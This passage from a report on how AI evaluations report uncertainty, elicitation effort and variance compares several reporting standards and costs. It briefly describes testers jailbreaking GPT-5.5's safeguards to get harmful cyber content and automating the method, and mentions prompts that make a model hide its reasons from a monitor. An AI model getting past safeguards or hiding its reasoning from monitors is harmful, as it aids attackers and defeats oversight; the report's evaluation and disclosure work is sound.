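| Variance components | Items 0.10, runs 0.12, formats 0.004 (3 degrees of freedom), exemplar sets 0.003 (2 degrees of freedom). Interactions assumed to be zero. |
| Not tested | Other languages, tool use, explanations requested after the answer |

If the 63% came from a hint test, the entry would also give how many answers switched with the hint and how many switched with the placebo.

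The entry lists the three judges' rates but leaves the differences between them out of the margin, because the tester didn't choose the judges at random.

Laboratories have long reported physical measurements in a similar way. NIST's *Reporting Uncertainty* sets out the US standards agency's policy of listing every component of uncertainty, explaining how the laboratory evaluated each one, and giving the degrees of freedom where appropriate. In this example, the degrees of freedom are the number of options minus one, which shows readers how little data lies behind an estimate. The policy also separates components evaluated statistically from those evaluated by other means, so the entry lists the zero for interactions as an assumption.

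Here is the same result reported badly:

> Model A's reasoning is faithful 63% of the time (95% CI 58% to 68%, n = 400).

The arithmetic is correct, but the sentence makes a claim about the model in general with a margin that applies only to one prompt and one judge. An interval that covered any admissible prompt would run from 46% to 80%. Another tester who used format A might get 55%, publish an equally narrow interval, and leave readers thinking that the model had changed or that someone had made a mistake. A developer could also choose the third judge and report 70% without stating anything false.

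### What papers and model reports leave out

Most published evaluations omit facts much more basic than variance components. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding, with full text available for 4,766. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers reported the date of the evaluation. Of the 524 that tested reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off. That setting alone was enough to change the ethical theory Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave for some of its moral verdicts.

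Omissions like these matter more when the conclusions are broad. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Such papers base a general claim on evidence from one condition, often an undemanding one. Small losses from several settings can also compound. If nine settings each independently preserved 90% of a model's performance, only 39% would remain.

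The audit is limited because a language model extracted the data, and the researchers checked it against other models on a sample of 150 papers because they couldn't afford human coders for the whole set. The papers are also academic studies, and few are safety audits. Reporting seems to be better in stronger journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a study by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 50.9% gave the date and 49.1% gave the exact prompt, but only 15.1% reported how they dealt with randomness in the model's output.

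Developers' reports on dangerous capabilities contain more detail, but they often describe the elicitation incompletely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that no report fully described the elicitation for any chemical or biological test or specified what result would have overturned its conclusions.

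In one case from their study, changing the test format revealed a difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers used their recommended format, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format it used but didn't explain that this easier version might conceal an improvement. Reed and colleagues applied a reporting standard that didn't exist when these reports came out in spring 2025, so newer reports may be better.

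### What the standards cover

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that adds seven fields on elicitation to existing guidelines: the model snapshot, evaluation date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy and sampling settings. Filling in these fields would identify a paper's elicitation condition well, but they don't cover the effort spent on elicitation or the variation between conditions.

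*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) borrows *pre-registration* from medicine and psychology. Evaluators record their goals, design and plan before they start, and later document any departures. This mainly guards against selective reporting. If the plan lists ten prompts and the results cover three, readers can ask about the other seven. Elicitation is hard to plan completely because testers learn from each failure, but they can decide beforehand which tasks to practise on and when to stop.

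*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US agency NIST, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to benchmark testing. NIST appears not to have issued a final version. The draft covers ways to optimise a model's performance, repeated trials and sensitivity analyses. Its statistical advice recognises two sources of variation, the sampling of responses and the choice of questions, and warns that prompt format may add variation that the analysis doesn't account for.

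Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST should go beyond a warning and have testers run each task several times, reword the prompts, change the environment and report how performance varies. Its evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which accuracy improved steadily from one generation to the next but reliability barely improved. It also recommends variance decomposition, mainly to show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. That would help with debugging, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the judge. Keller and colleagues give NIST a suitable statistical method in AI 800-3, and testers could extend that method to prompts and judges.

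*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes further on reporting elicitation effort. The Network, which brings together nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why. It also recommends repeated trials, margins of error and human checks on judge models. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result, but it says the absolute number of questions matters more. In the 63% example, keeping only 100 of the 400 questions for the final test would double the smallest margin of error, from 4.6 to 9.2 points.

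Its guide excludes *propensity* evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. OpenAI also leaves claims about propensity unresolved in its playbook. How often a model reports its real reasons is closer to a propensity than a capability, so testers of explanations have to adapt guidance written for other kinds of evaluation.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. Like the interval in the bad version of the 63% result, this one reflects how the score could vary with different questions, but not with different prompts.

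*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the standard that Reed and colleagues applied, comes closest to covering both effort and variance. For full credit, a developer must describe its elicitation methods in detail, including token or time limits and sampling settings, and say how hard it tried to get around the model's safeguards. The developer must also report a margin of error, the number of runs and the results under major alternative conditions, such as different tools. A developer that tried no alternatives can still get full credit by explaining why. The standard grades only the reporting, so a poor evaluation can score well if the developer describes it fully.

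Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, focuses more on elicitation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must minimise under-elicitation with methods that are at least state of the art, such as scaffolding, fine-tuning and extra computing power. These methods must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, but a developer could meet the terms on elicitation by making a strong effort and reporting a single best score.

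| Document | Elicitation effort | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI | Not in its elicitation fields | Not in its elicitation fields |
| PREP-Eval | Indirectly, through the registered plan | Indirectly, through the registered plan |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Advice on optimising performance | Runs and questions, with a warning about prompt format |
| International Network | Records of all settings tried and discarded | Repeated trials and margins of error |
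| OpenAI's playbook | Methods, budget and cost | Whether the score still rises with the budget |
| STREAM | Methods, limits and work on bypassing safeguards | Margins of error, number of runs and alternative conditions |
| EU Code, per Future of Life Institute | State-of-the-art methods, matched to likely misusers | No stated spread across conditions |

None of these clearly requires separate figures for the variation due to prompts and the variation due to judges. A tester who wants to publish an entry like Model A's will have to combine several of these.

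Developers' own safety frameworks are a weaker source of commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) graded 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest score of the four areas.

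These grades cover overall risk management, so a low grade doesn't show that a company elicits its models badly. They also measure what companies promise rather than what they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. It also finds that five leading developers have since published fuller frameworks, though some still lack numerical thresholds or independent audits.

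Legal enforcement may encourage developers to make vaguer promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A violation would be much easier to prove if the developer had promised a certain number of engineer-weeks of elicitation than if it had promised "appropriate" testing.

### How much this costs

Measuring variance costs far more than reporting it. The pilot for Model A needed 2,400 traces, six times as many as the main test. The 7,200 labels from three judges would cost about $35 at the price Young paid for Claude Sonnet 4. Most testers could afford that for short questions, but a similar pilot for agents soon becomes expensive. Running ten tasks twice under each of 12 prompts takes 240 runs, which would cost about $40,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's test network.

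The Network leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first. The exact condition and the log of discarded settings are obvious candidates, because evaluators already have this information and only have to save it. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria.

Next, the tester can spread the existing runs over more prompts, which needs no extra traces. The average would then depend less on any one prompt, even without a pilot to measure the margin. A tester who can't do this can make the narrower claim about one prompt, which takes no extra work.

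### Details that could help an attacker

A full account of how testers got a model to attack a network might help someone else do the same. OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards by AISI, in which expert testers found a way to get harmful cyber content in response to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then built software that applied the method automatically across a long conversation, and publishing that software would have given readers an attack tool.

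ISED suggests disclosing different amounts to different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, get more sensitive details under suitable controls, and the developer gets the detailed findings, including the weaknesses it needs to fix. The same approach can protect test questions, which lose their value if they end up in a later model's training data.

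For a cyber test, the successful prompts and the scaffold's code would go only to the developer and trusted bodies. The number of conditions tried, the engineers' hours, the token budget and the spread of scores could nearly always be public. An attacker might learn from these figures that persistence helps, but not what to do. Most tests of explanations are even less dangerous, though a prompt that reliably makes a model hide its reasons from a monitor would be worth withholding.

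A developer could also use secrecy to hide a weak evaluation, by saying that its elicitation was thorough but the details were too dangerous to share. McCaslin and colleagues therefore give credit for omitted details only if the developer has shown them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and that party vouches for them in the report. How reliable that statement is depends on the third party's access, so the third party should state whether it read the transcripts and the log of failed attempts or only the developer's summary.
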